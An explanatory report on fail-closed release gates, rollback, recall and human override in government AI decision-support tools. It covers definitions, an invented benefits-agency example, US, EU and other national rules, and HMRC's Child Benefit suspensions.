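# Fail-closed design, rollback and human override in government AI decision-support systems

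## What fail-closed, rollback and override mean

A decision-support system is software that informs a decision made by an official. Its output may be a score, flag, summary or draft, and each output concerns one case or question. Governments use these systems where officials have more material than they have time to read. In a benefits agency, a system can score claims by the likelihood of overpayment, and a caseworker decides whether to open a review. In an intelligence service, it can summarize intercepted messages and public records, and an analyst edits the summary before a commander acts on it. In a food-safety inspectorate, it can rank premises by expected risk, and a manager uses the ranking to plan the week's visits.

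The process is much the same in all three. Records come in from the agency's own files and from other bodies, such as an employer's payroll return, a shipping manifest or last year's inspection results. The model, which is the trained component, turns those records into an output. An official reads the output alongside the rest of the file and decides. The decision then leads to a result such as a letter to a claimant, a debt on an account or an order to a patrol.

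*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), whose definitions cover people as well as machines, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a payroll return filed under the wrong person. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the wrong income figure. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service, here when a score built on the wrong income reaches the caseworker. Many errors never cause a failure, but when one does, the failure introduces a fault into whatever relies on the output, here the caseworker's decision. A release gate, the component outside the model that decides whether an output reaches its user, is the last point where an error can be stopped before it affects anyone outside the system.

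### Doors that lock and doors that open

An electric door lock is the usual illustration of failing open and failing closed. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that one type of lock needs power to stay locked, so a power cut lets in anyone outside. This type fails open. The other type needs power to unlock, so it stays locked in a power cut and fails closed. People inside can usually leave with either type, because on most such doors the electric part controls only the way in. Where the lock affects the way out, building codes typically require it to release on a fire alarm or a loss of power.

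In decision support, a system fails open if the gate releases an output even though a check on it has failed or could not run. It fails closed if the gate withholds the output in those circumstances. A caseworker who receives no score can still decide the claim from the file. This way of working without the AI output is called the fallback process, and it is the counterpart of the free way out.

Terms related to fail-closed are easily confused, partly because the lock trade uses "fail safe" for a door that opens on failure, while many computing texts use it for a system that refuses. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes *fail secure*, the formal name for fail-closed, from *fail safe*. A system that fails secure ends its functions in a way that preserves its secure state, though the failure may still damage something. A system that fails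 safe ends them in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, though the failure may still compromise security. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm from each is about equal to the benefit correct service would have provided.

A system can fail closed, by blocking doubtful outputs, without failing safe, which means limiting harm. For example, an inspectorate's system that withholds every doubtful ranking fails closed, but it has not failed safe if a dangerous kitchen then goes unvisited. The safe state is the condition, chosen in advance, that does the least harm while the system is not trusted, and withholding outputs is only one option.

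A fail-silent system delivers nothing when it fails, and officials can mistake that silence for a result. For example, if a tool flags only suspicious claims and the gate withholds a flag, the claim looks the same as one with nothing wrong. A fail-closed system for officials therefore needs a visible notice in place of the missing output.

Fail-fast describes how soon a component detects its own faults. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985), written for Tandem Computers, says that a software module should either work correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop. The module does this by routinely checking its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. A fail-fast import module would halt on a garbled payroll file instead of passing it on. Whether the whole system then fails closed depends on the gate. If the gate treats a missing result as "no objection",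 the system fails open even though the module is fail-fast. NIST's term *fail soft* means stopping only the affected functions that are not essential, for example the written summaries but not the scores.

### Refusal as the default

The principle behind failing closed comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, nobody should have access by default, and the mechanism should identify the conditions for granting it. The alternative is to let everyone in by default and identify the conditions for keeping people out.

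They start from the premise that designers of large systems will make mistakes. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have been let in, which is safe and quickly noticed. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, a mistake tends to admit someone who should have been kept out, and nobody may notice in normal use.

A release gate can also be coded with a rule of exclusion or a rule of permission. Under a rule of exclusion, the gate blocks the output if a check reports a problem, so the output goes through when a check times out and reports nothing. Under a rule of permission, the gate releases the output only if every check has reported a pass, so the same timeout blocks it.

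However, the principle is weaker when applied to advice than to access. A locked-out user complains, which leads to the quick discovery that Saltzer and Schroeder relied on. A caseworker who gets no overpayment score may simply carry on, and few will report that it is missing. The agency therefore has to make these failures visible by notifying the official when an output is withheld and by having someone review a count of withheld outputs.

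Deciding whether to release a score is also harder than deciding whether to grant access. An access check can compare a request with a list of authorised people, but no list of correct scores exists at the moment of release. The gate has to rely on the conditions under which the score was produced, so a score can pass and still be wrong. It checks whether the input records are complete and current, whether the running version is the one the agency approved, and whether every check ran and passed.

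And refusal does not finish the matter. A person denied access to a file stays out of it, but a claim without a score still needs a decision, so the worth of withholding depends on how well the office works without the tool. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves counted preventing an authorised user from reaching information as a security violation, alongside leaks and tampering. Gray put the two sides into a pair of definitions: reliability is not doing the wrong thing, and availability is doing the right thing within the required time. Failing closed buys the first with the second. He expressed availability as

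Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR),

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. On his figures, a ninety-minute outage every two weeks gives 99.6 per cent. The percentage sounds comfortable, but as he pointed out, outages usually come at times of peak demand.

### Wrong answers that look right

A crash is the easy case because there is no output to release, but analytic systems seldom crash. If an empty income field reaches a scoring model as a zero, the model can still return a score in the normal range. A language model summarising a file with missing pages can write a fluent paragraph about the pages it has. Avižienis and colleagues call the delivery of wrong information a content failure, as distinct from a timing failure or a halt. They also separate signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A plausible wrong score is an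 unsignalled content failure. Because it looks like a correct score, several people can handle it without noticing the error, as happened with a chatbot's false finding about a ship's cargo in spring 2026, which officials treated as regular intelligence, according to CNN's reporting in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

Trying again does not help much either. A model that reads an outdated table of benefit rates will give the same wrong answer every time. Retrying works better for a fault like a dropped connection to a payroll database. Gray conjectured that most faults left in mature software are "soft" in this way, so resetting the program and repeating the operation usually works because the rare combination of circumstances that caused the fault has passed.

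Some failures lie in the specification itself. A model trained on the claims that investigators pursued in the past may pass every technical check and predict very well which claims they would pursue, yet still be a poor guide to which claims were overpaid. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was a failure.

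A system can therefore fail closed only on faults that something detects. The detector may be a program that compares this month's income with last month's, a caseworker who knows the local employer, or a claimant who appeals. Detectors can raise false alarms and miss real failures. Human detectors are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, so an official at the end of the process may not stop a wrong score. A trigger is a measured condition from a detector that causes the gate to withhold one output or suspend the system, and saying that a system "fails closed" means little until its builders name the triggers.

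### Overrides, and what people call rollback

"Override" covers three powers, and "rollback" often serves as the name for three quite separate jobs.

| Action | What happens | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Case override | An official sets aside or changes the output in one case | The system, which will treat the next such case the same way |
| System stop | An authorised person suspends all outputs of the system or of one function | Outputs already issued |
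| Release override | An authorised person releases an output that the gate has withheld | Whatever made the gate withhold it |
| System rollback | Engineers return the model, prompts, data, rules and settings to an earlier recorded version | Outputs and decisions that the later version has already produced or informed |
| Recall | The agency finds and withdraws issued outputs and warns everyone who received them | Decisions that relied on them |
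| Reversal | The agency undoes or repairs a decision that relied on a recalled output | The fault in the system, unless someone has also dealt with that |

A case override and a system stop both reduce reliance on the system, while a release override increases it by showing an official an output that a check has rejected or never examined. If an agency gives staff "the power to override" without saying which kind, it is unclear whether they may overrule the system's advice or its safeguards. A system stop is similar to what Avižienis and colleagues call a service shutdown, which an authorised person or system orders, as distinct from an outage, which a failure causes. Letting the system issue outputs again after a stop is a separate decision, called the return to service, and should not happen automatically when the servers come back up.

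Confusing the rollback terms does more damage. Engineers who restore last week's version can truthfully report that they have rolled back, and a minister may take this to mean that the harm is undone, but every letter sent based on the bad version's output is still in force. Recall depends on lineage, the record linking each output to its inputs and system version, and to the documents and decisions that used it. Without lineage, the agency knows that some outputs were wrong but not where they went. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder described control over information after its release as "putting strings on information", and found that few computer systems attempted it and that their mechanisms were incomplete. One of their examples, a system called ADEPT, kept a limited form of lineage by tracking the secrecy level of all the data that went into a file and labelling the result with the highest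 level.

### An invented benefit tool

The agency and figures in this example are invented. A benefits agency runs a tool that scores 2,000 claims for possible overpayment in each eight-hour working day, or 250 an hour. It reads the claim form, the payment history and employers' pay returns, gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and writes the caseworker a short summary of its reasons. The caseworker decides whether to leave the claim alone, ask for more information or open an overpayment review. If the tool stopped for ninety minutes, the length of outage in Gray's calculation, caseworkers would have 375 claims to handle without a score.

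Suppose that 20 of the invented tool's 2,000 scores are wrong one day. Its checks catch 12 of these but also wrongly flag 2 per cent of the 1,980 correct scores, or about 40. The gate therefore withholds about 52 scores, roughly three-quarters of which are correct. The other eight wrong scores reach caseworkers, even though the gate worked as designed.

In this invented agency, an evening update makes the tool count one employer's pay figures twice, and the next morning a claimant who works there gets a score of 87. A check finds that her recorded income has doubled in a month, so the gate withholds the score and shows the caseworker a notice instead. A duty manager assumes that she has a new job and releases the score, which is a release override. The caseworker could still check the payslip and set the score aside, which would be a case override, but he accepts it and sends a letter demanding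 £640. That afternoon a colleague notices and reports the same doubling on another claim, and the head of service orders a system stop. Engineers trace the fault to the update and carry out a system rollback, restoring the version from before the update. New scores will be right once the head of service approves the return to service, but the 87 is still on the claimant's file and the letter is on its way to her. In the recall, staff use the lineage record to find every score that drew on the doubled figures, withdraw those scores, and warn the caseworkers and the debt team. The reversal comes last, when the agency cancels the demand, tells the claimant in writing, and repays anything she has already sent.

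## What laws and official policies require

In the invented benefits agency, staff could stop the tool, restore the earlier version and cancel a wrong demand because someone had prepared for each step. Few public bodies have a legal duty to prepare for all three. A statute binds whoever it names and usually carries a penalty. An internal government policy binds departments, but members of the public often cannot enforce it. Guidance is not binding. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* against treating these three as interchangeable, since guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for ignoring it.

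### The US federal memorandum

In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, directly addresses fail-safes. It is an internal policy issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and binds executive departments and independent regulators. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue over a missing fail-safe on the basis of the policy alone.

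The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. Decision-support systems can be high-impact even though an official always makes the final decision. OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services, deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, and imposing penalties in benefit cases. If the invented agency were a US federal one, its overpayment tool would probably fall within that list.

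An agency can rebut the presumption, since under a footnote AI may form part of such a process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. An official must then explain this in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI. If the invented agency's caseworkers open a review almost every time the score is above 80, the score is the principal basis in practice, even if the agency argues that they decide from the whole file and treat the score as one item among many. The memorandum includes no test for whether an output is a principal basis, such as a minimum rate at which officials disagree with the system.

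Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and a feedback channel. As part of human oversight, an agency must provide "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

The second half of that qualifier is more worrying than "practicable", which agencies would at least have to argue on grounds of cost and engineering. An agency that has never withheld a doubtful output could claim that a fail-safe is inconsistent with its existing practices, which would excuse the agencies that need one most. OMB also does not define "fail-safe". NIST defines the term in terms of limiting damage, so a system that released a doubtful score with a prominent warning might satisfy the clause.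 A fail-closed gate would comply, but the memorandum does not require one.

In a footnote to the clause, OMB accepts that some automated safety mechanisms must act immediately to prevent harm, and that waiting for a person to approve their activation would not be practicable. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. For decision support, this suggests that a release gate may withhold an output without human approval. The footnote waives only that approval, and the fail-safe is still required, so an agency could hardly cite the footnote as a reason for having no gate.

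If high-impact AI is not performing at an appropriate level, OMB requires the agency to have a plan to discontinue it until the agency complies. If the agency cannot properly mitigate the risk, it must end the use altogether. When a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality, which can leave the rest of the information system running. OMB does not specify what "safely" involves. If the invented agency switched off its tool at noon, claimants from the morning would have scores and those from the afternoon would not, so caseworkers might treat similar claims differently.

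The memorandum does not require agencies to keep or restore an earlier version of a system. It requires monitoring that can detect changes to the system and its data after deployment, and processes for traceability "where possible", which is weaker than the lineage a recall needs. Agencies must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. This helps a claimant who suspects a mistake, but it does not oblige the agency to look for other people whose files contain the same wrong figure.

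### A rule that fails closed

The memorandum works much like a release gate. Agencies must document that the minimum practices are in place for high-impact uses and stop any use that lacks them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar rule for files, denying access unless it is explicitly permitted, but here the rule applies to a whole system.

The policy also lets a Chief AI Officer override a requirement for a specific application by issuing a waiver after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and may revoke it at any time. OMB must be told of a waiver within 30 days, and the public must get a summary as far as the law allows. These conditions are stricter than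 many agencies would think to set for a duty manager releasing a single score.

Pilot projects are exempt from these requirements if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the minimum practices to a pilot where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so a trial on a few thousand benefit claims could qualify or not, depending on the officer. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the new memorandum added the pilot exemption to the 2024 rules and dropped their opt-out provisions.

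The Intelligence Community is exempt from the minimum practices, although OMB encourages its members to adopt them. The memorandum does not apply at all to AI used as a component of a national security system. The memorandum therefore does not require a fail-safe when an intelligence service uses AI to summarise intercepted messages for a commander, even if an important decision depends on the summary.

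### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

Some agencies reported full compliance. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, although its new inventory listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and it retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. FedScoop describes those four as "rolled back", which here refers to the status of the projects, not to restoring an earlier version of the software.

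NASA told reporters that its one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and an independent review was not yet complete. The State Department provided no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.

The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records-management system as not high-impact, and its one deployed high-impact use had still not met all the requirements. The Department of Energy also reclassified two Microsoft office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassifying a system removes the fail-safe duty without the risk assessment that a waiver requires. FedScoop found one waiver in use, also at Energy, and it exempted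 a system from independent review even though the department did not class that system as high-impact.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. It runs one of the most contested high-impact tools, Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to identify people from photographs.

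These are mostly the agencies' own accounts, and an inventory entry for a fail-safe does not show that anyone has tested it. An outside review in March 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, covered privacy instead. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the review found OMB's guidance fully addressed two of ten privacy challenges and partly addressed the other eight. One gap was unclear advice on how to evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive information.

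Classification will matter more as agencies use more AI systems. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, and they varied widely in how many they disclosed as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring. The two positions are compatible only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision, which depends on how much weight recruiters give it.

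### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, who uses it. A benefits agency that buys a scoring tool is a deployer. If it substantially modifies the tool, it takes on the provider's duties as well. The Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

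Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output (a case override). Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (a system stop). The Act does not define a safe state, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a survey by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, found no other instrument that does.

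Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as optional measures, so a provider could comply in another way and supply a tool that has a stop button but no fallback.

For a public body, the duty in Article 26(5) may be the more practical one. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. This duty is weakened by letting the deployer decide whether it has such a reason. An agency under pressure to clear a backlog can decide that a run of odd scores is not yet a risk. Perez also points out that no public authority can operate the Article 14 stop, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

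The EU AI Act uses "recall" to mean returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A market surveillance authority could therefore recall a faulty scoring tool while every wrong score it had produced stayed on file.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet to a benefits tool. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI embedded in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Public bodies buying systems now will probably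 still be using them in December 2027, and adding a stop or an override to a finished product is harder than requiring it in the contract.

### Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and NIST

Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. The AI-specific requirements for their public bodies therefore come mainly from government policy.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist an official as well as those that decide alone. As issued in 2019, it sorts systems into four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan or backup system in case the system is unavailable. Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. The directive names a fallback process, which the US memorandum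 does not. But that process is for outages, and it may be little use when the system is running normally and its scores are wrong. Staff would first have to notice the error and declare the system unavailable.

Australia's 2025 technical standard for government use of AI, published by the Digital Transformation Agency, includes safe rollback to an earlier version among its deployment practices. The UK government's AI Playbook, guidance published the same year, advises departments to have people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced and to plan how they would intervene.

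In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand that they are responsible for doing so. This condition also covers a system that gives poor advice without any technical fault, which a rule about outages would not cover.

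### How much of this is law

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven contained a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when the system may run again.

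Thirteen of the forty entries are US state statutes on companion chatbots. They all address the same problem, and counting them as one entry would change the proportion to seven out of 28. Perez also omits M-25-21, which seems to meet his criterion because it requires agencies to discontinue non-compliant uses. Neither point changes his finding about what happens after a stop.

Only the EU law, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts target systems already in operation. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or reassessment. The Korean power is for preventing imminent harm to life or body, so it would not cover a tool that sends incorrect debt letters. One of the Chinese measures requires providers to keep the relevant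 records when they stop a service because of a major security threat. Perez found no other instrument in force that specifies what to preserve.

Rollback appears mainly in voluntary documents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suggests a rollback plan and a way to turn features off. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires its developers to describe both, along with the time each takes to reach every endpoint. The timing matters because users keep receiving the faulty version's outputs until the change reaches their endpoint.

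An agency can also lose access to an AI tool because of a decision made outside the agency. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Access returned in stages, with the last on 1 July. The order was an export-control measure, and Perez uses it to show that US law has no dedicated power for such cases. Any public body with a tool built on one of those models would have needed a fallback process on the day of the withdrawal, whatever its own rules required.

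The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would require developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps for a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Under such an order, the developer would also have to preserve the model and its operating data. The bill is not law, and an overpayment score falls well short of its threshold of harm.

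The table sets out where each measure appears and how far the provision goes.

| Measure | Where it appears | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | EU AI Act; OMB memorandum; Vietnam's law; NIST's MANAGE 2.4 | The EU duties for benefits tools start in December 2027. OMB's duty covers high-impact AI only. NIST's item is voluntary. |
| Fallback | Canada's directive; EU AI Act | Canada requires a contingency plan or backup at the two higher impact levels. The EU Act makes backup plans optional. |
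| Rollback | Australia's technical standard; ISO/IEC 42001; Microsoft's standard | None of these is a statute. |
| Restart rule | OMB memorandum | The agency must achieve compliance first. The memorandum names no test for this and nobody to approve the restart. |
| Repair for those affected | OMB memorandum; Canada's directive | Both offer ways to challenge a decision, which depend on the affected person coming forward. |

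## Choosing what the system does when it fails

Neither the EU AI Act nor the fail-safe clause in the US federal memorandum defines the safe state, so each agency has to choose its own. The agency should do this before anyone builds a release gate, and should first decide what closes when the system fails.

A benefits office that fails closed can stop at least two things, the release of a score to a caseworker and the payment to a claimant. In the invented benefits agency, the gate withholds a score when a claimant's recorded income doubles in a month. If the payment system then held her money because the score was missing, a check meant to protect her from an unreliable score would cut off her benefits. Holding the payment would keep public money from going out while the data are in doubt, but it would have the same effect on the claimant as a refusal, even though no official had decided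 to refuse her.

The score and the payment need separate rules. When the system withholds a score for a claim already in payment, the simplest rule is that the agency keeps paying and the caseworker decides from the file. A new claim is harder because there is no payment to continue and every day of waiting costs the claimant money. The agency has to either set a deadline for someone to decide without the score or make a provisional payment.

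### Child benefit and the travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used the opposite default in 2025. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. The Home Office matched HMRC's claimant records against airline data and sent back a list of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. Each match served the same purpose as a flag from a scoring tool.

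According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, HMRC suspended each family's payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and asked for proof of UK residence in the same letter. If the family did not reply within a month, HMRC ended the benefit.

HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish residence. The data record who intended to travel, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. A claimant who flew out and returned by ferry, or who came home to Northern Ireland across the land border, could appear never to have come back. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked first for signs of a UK job in payroll tax records, and cleared 527 of 4,183 matches before any payment stopped. Those staff were not available in time for the full rollout, and HMRC judged the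 check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A working-level meeting moved the check to the end of the process, so even families with an obvious UK job lost their payments before anyone checked their payroll records.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments on 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had found 9,010 of the claimants (38 per cent) ineligible. Another 14,156 (59 per cent) were eligible or had passed the payroll check, and 628 cases were still open. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants. That seems to count only the 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed through an enquiry and to omit the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although their payments had stopped too.

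Neither total is exact. Some families counted as ineligible may have been eligible but never answered the letter. HMRC also later allowed people to confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through.

HMRC defended immediate suspension by pointing to the pilot, in which 61 per cent of enquiries found an ineligible claim, against 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks. But a hit rate alone cannot justify the default. Let p be the share of suspended claims that prove ineligible, B the money saved by stopping an ineligible claim at once instead of after a warning, and H the harm of interrupting an eligible one. Suspending first is worthwhile only if

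p × B > (1 − p) × H.

At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for one child, four weeks' warning costs £108.20 per ineligible claim if HMRC never recovers the money. Suspending first makes sense if the harm to an eligible family is worth less than about £172 on the pilot's results, or about £69 on the rollout's. An eligible family whose payments are suspended temporarily loses £108 and has to find travel tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor. Giving all 9,010 ineligible claimants four more weeks would have cost just under £1 million on the same assumptions, while HMRC put its gross savings from the rollout at £60 million.

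The National Audit Office reports no such calculation. HMRC's internal audit found that nobody had formally assessed the risk of the changes, and that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. HMRC's equality assessment had described the effect on eligible families as a small administrative burden. Dame Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, called dropping the checks a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

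HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. It brought back a simpler payroll check, restored payments, apologised and offered compensation to people who could show loss or distress. By April 2026, 51 claimants had received £3,200 between them.

HMRC had changed the default by the time enquiries restarted in March 2026, so claimants now get at least a month to reply before it suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. Staff check payroll records first, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC also started with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, compared with more than 5,000 in the busiest week of the first rollout.

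### Payment until the hearing

American welfare law adopted a similar default half a century earlier. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that welfare officials must offer a hearing before they end someone's payments. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, and a chance to present evidence in person and confront adverse witnesses. An impartial official must then decide, giving reasons and indicating the evidence relied on. The hearing need not resemble a trial. The courts rejected state and city officials' argument that an informal review beforehand and a full hearing afterwards were enough.

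Continued payment is the safe state while eligibility is in dispute, and the treasury bears the cost of any mistake until the hearing. The Court chose this because recipients had more to lose than the government. A later hearing can restore the money, but a recipient may go without food until then. In lines quoted by NCLEJ, a US legal advocacy group, the Court weighed the wish to protect public funds against the need of a recipient who is by definition destitute.

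In his dissent, as Infoplease's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)* recounts, Justice Black pointed out that some of the nine million welfare recipients were surely ineligible, and objected that the government would have to keep paying people who its officials believed had no right to the money. His objection gets stronger as hearings get slower, because an agency that takes a year to hold one has chosen a far more expensive safe state than an agency that takes two weeks.

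The Court's reasoning also depends on need, and some families who receive Child Benefit are financially comfortable. But HMRC could not tell from a flight record which families these were. HMRC now gives claimants a month's notice, which is a weaker form of the same protection because they have time to send documents but do not get a hearing.

### A procedure for choosing the safe state

An agency can work through four steps for each kind of output.

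1. List what the output can cause, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Follow it past the official's desk to the letter, debt or patrol that may result.
2. Ask what happens if the output is missing for an hour, a day and a month. Answer for the official and for the person affected, because the answers often differ.
3. Choose the state that does least harm over those periods. Withholding the output is one possibility. Others are to keep the last output that passed its checks, to show the official the source records, or to call a person.
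4. Set the time after which delay itself becomes the harm, and decide what will happen then.

The table shows these steps applied to four kinds of system. The entries and time limits are illustrative, and an agency would set its own from its records.

| Output | What a wrong one can cause | Missing for an hour | Missing for a day | Missing for a month | Safe state and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
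| Benefit flag | A false debt, or an overpayment that nobody notices | Very little | Caseworkers start to fall behind | Overpayments grow, and so do the debts that claimants must later repay | Keep paying and decide from the file. After two weeks, check a random sample of claims by hand. |
| Intelligence summary | An order based on something that did not happen | Serious if a commander must act within the hour | Analysts get through less material | Analysts miss slow changes | Give the analyst the source messages and a notice that there is no summary. At the commander's deadline, the analyst reports what is still unread. |
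| Flood warning | A needless evacuation, or deaths after a false all-clear | People may drown while officials take silence for safety | The same, over a wider area | Forecasters work from gauges alone and may miss a flood | Alert the duty forecaster at once and keep existing warnings in force. After ten minutes without a reply, call the next forecaster. |
| Inspection ranking | A wasted visit, or a dangerous kitchen left unvisited | Nothing | Very little, as the week's visits are already planned | New risks go unvisited | Use the last ranking that passed its checks. After two weeks, plan from complaints and the time since each last visit. |

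Failing silently is most dangerous in the flood system, where a blocked warning looks the same as a day with no flood risk, so the safe state has to alert someone. False alarms are also harmful because people may ignore the next one, which is why, in the table, uncertain cases go to a forecaster and not straight to the public.

An old output can be a good safe state if the facts change slowly. A week-old ranking of restaurants is still mostly right, but a flood forecast of the same age is useless. A long gap in benefit flags harms claimants, because someone overpaid by mistake for six months has to repay more than someone whose case an official catches in the first month.

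For a system that handles a steady flow of cases, the speed of the fallback process largely determines the time limit. If *a* cases arrive each day and staff can decide *f* of them without the tool, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *f*)*t*. If staff take cases in order, the newest case waits (*a* − *f*)*t* / *f* days.

Suppose that all 2,000 daily claims in the invented agency are new, that caseworkers can decide 1,500 a day without scores, and that the agency has promised nobody will wait more than five working days. The agency would reach that limit after 15 working days, with 7,500 claims in the queue. If caseworkers could decide only 1,000 a day, it would reach the limit after five working days. The harm also outlasts the outage, because with the tool back and room for 250 extra claims a day, the agency would need 30 working days to clear the 7,500.

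### Letting software say yes but not no

Some agencies set different safe states for favourable and adverse results. Under this approach, called asymmetric automation, software alone may support a favourable result, but an adverse result needs a person. The usual argument is that a wrong approval costs public money, a loss that all taxpayers share and the agency may recover, while a wrong refusal falls on one person who may be unable to challenge it.

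"Favourable" has to mean the less harmful result, even if it is not the one people want. In the flood system, people want the all-clear, but a wrong all-clear can kill them. The software may therefore raise a warning without human approval, but only a forecaster should cancel it.

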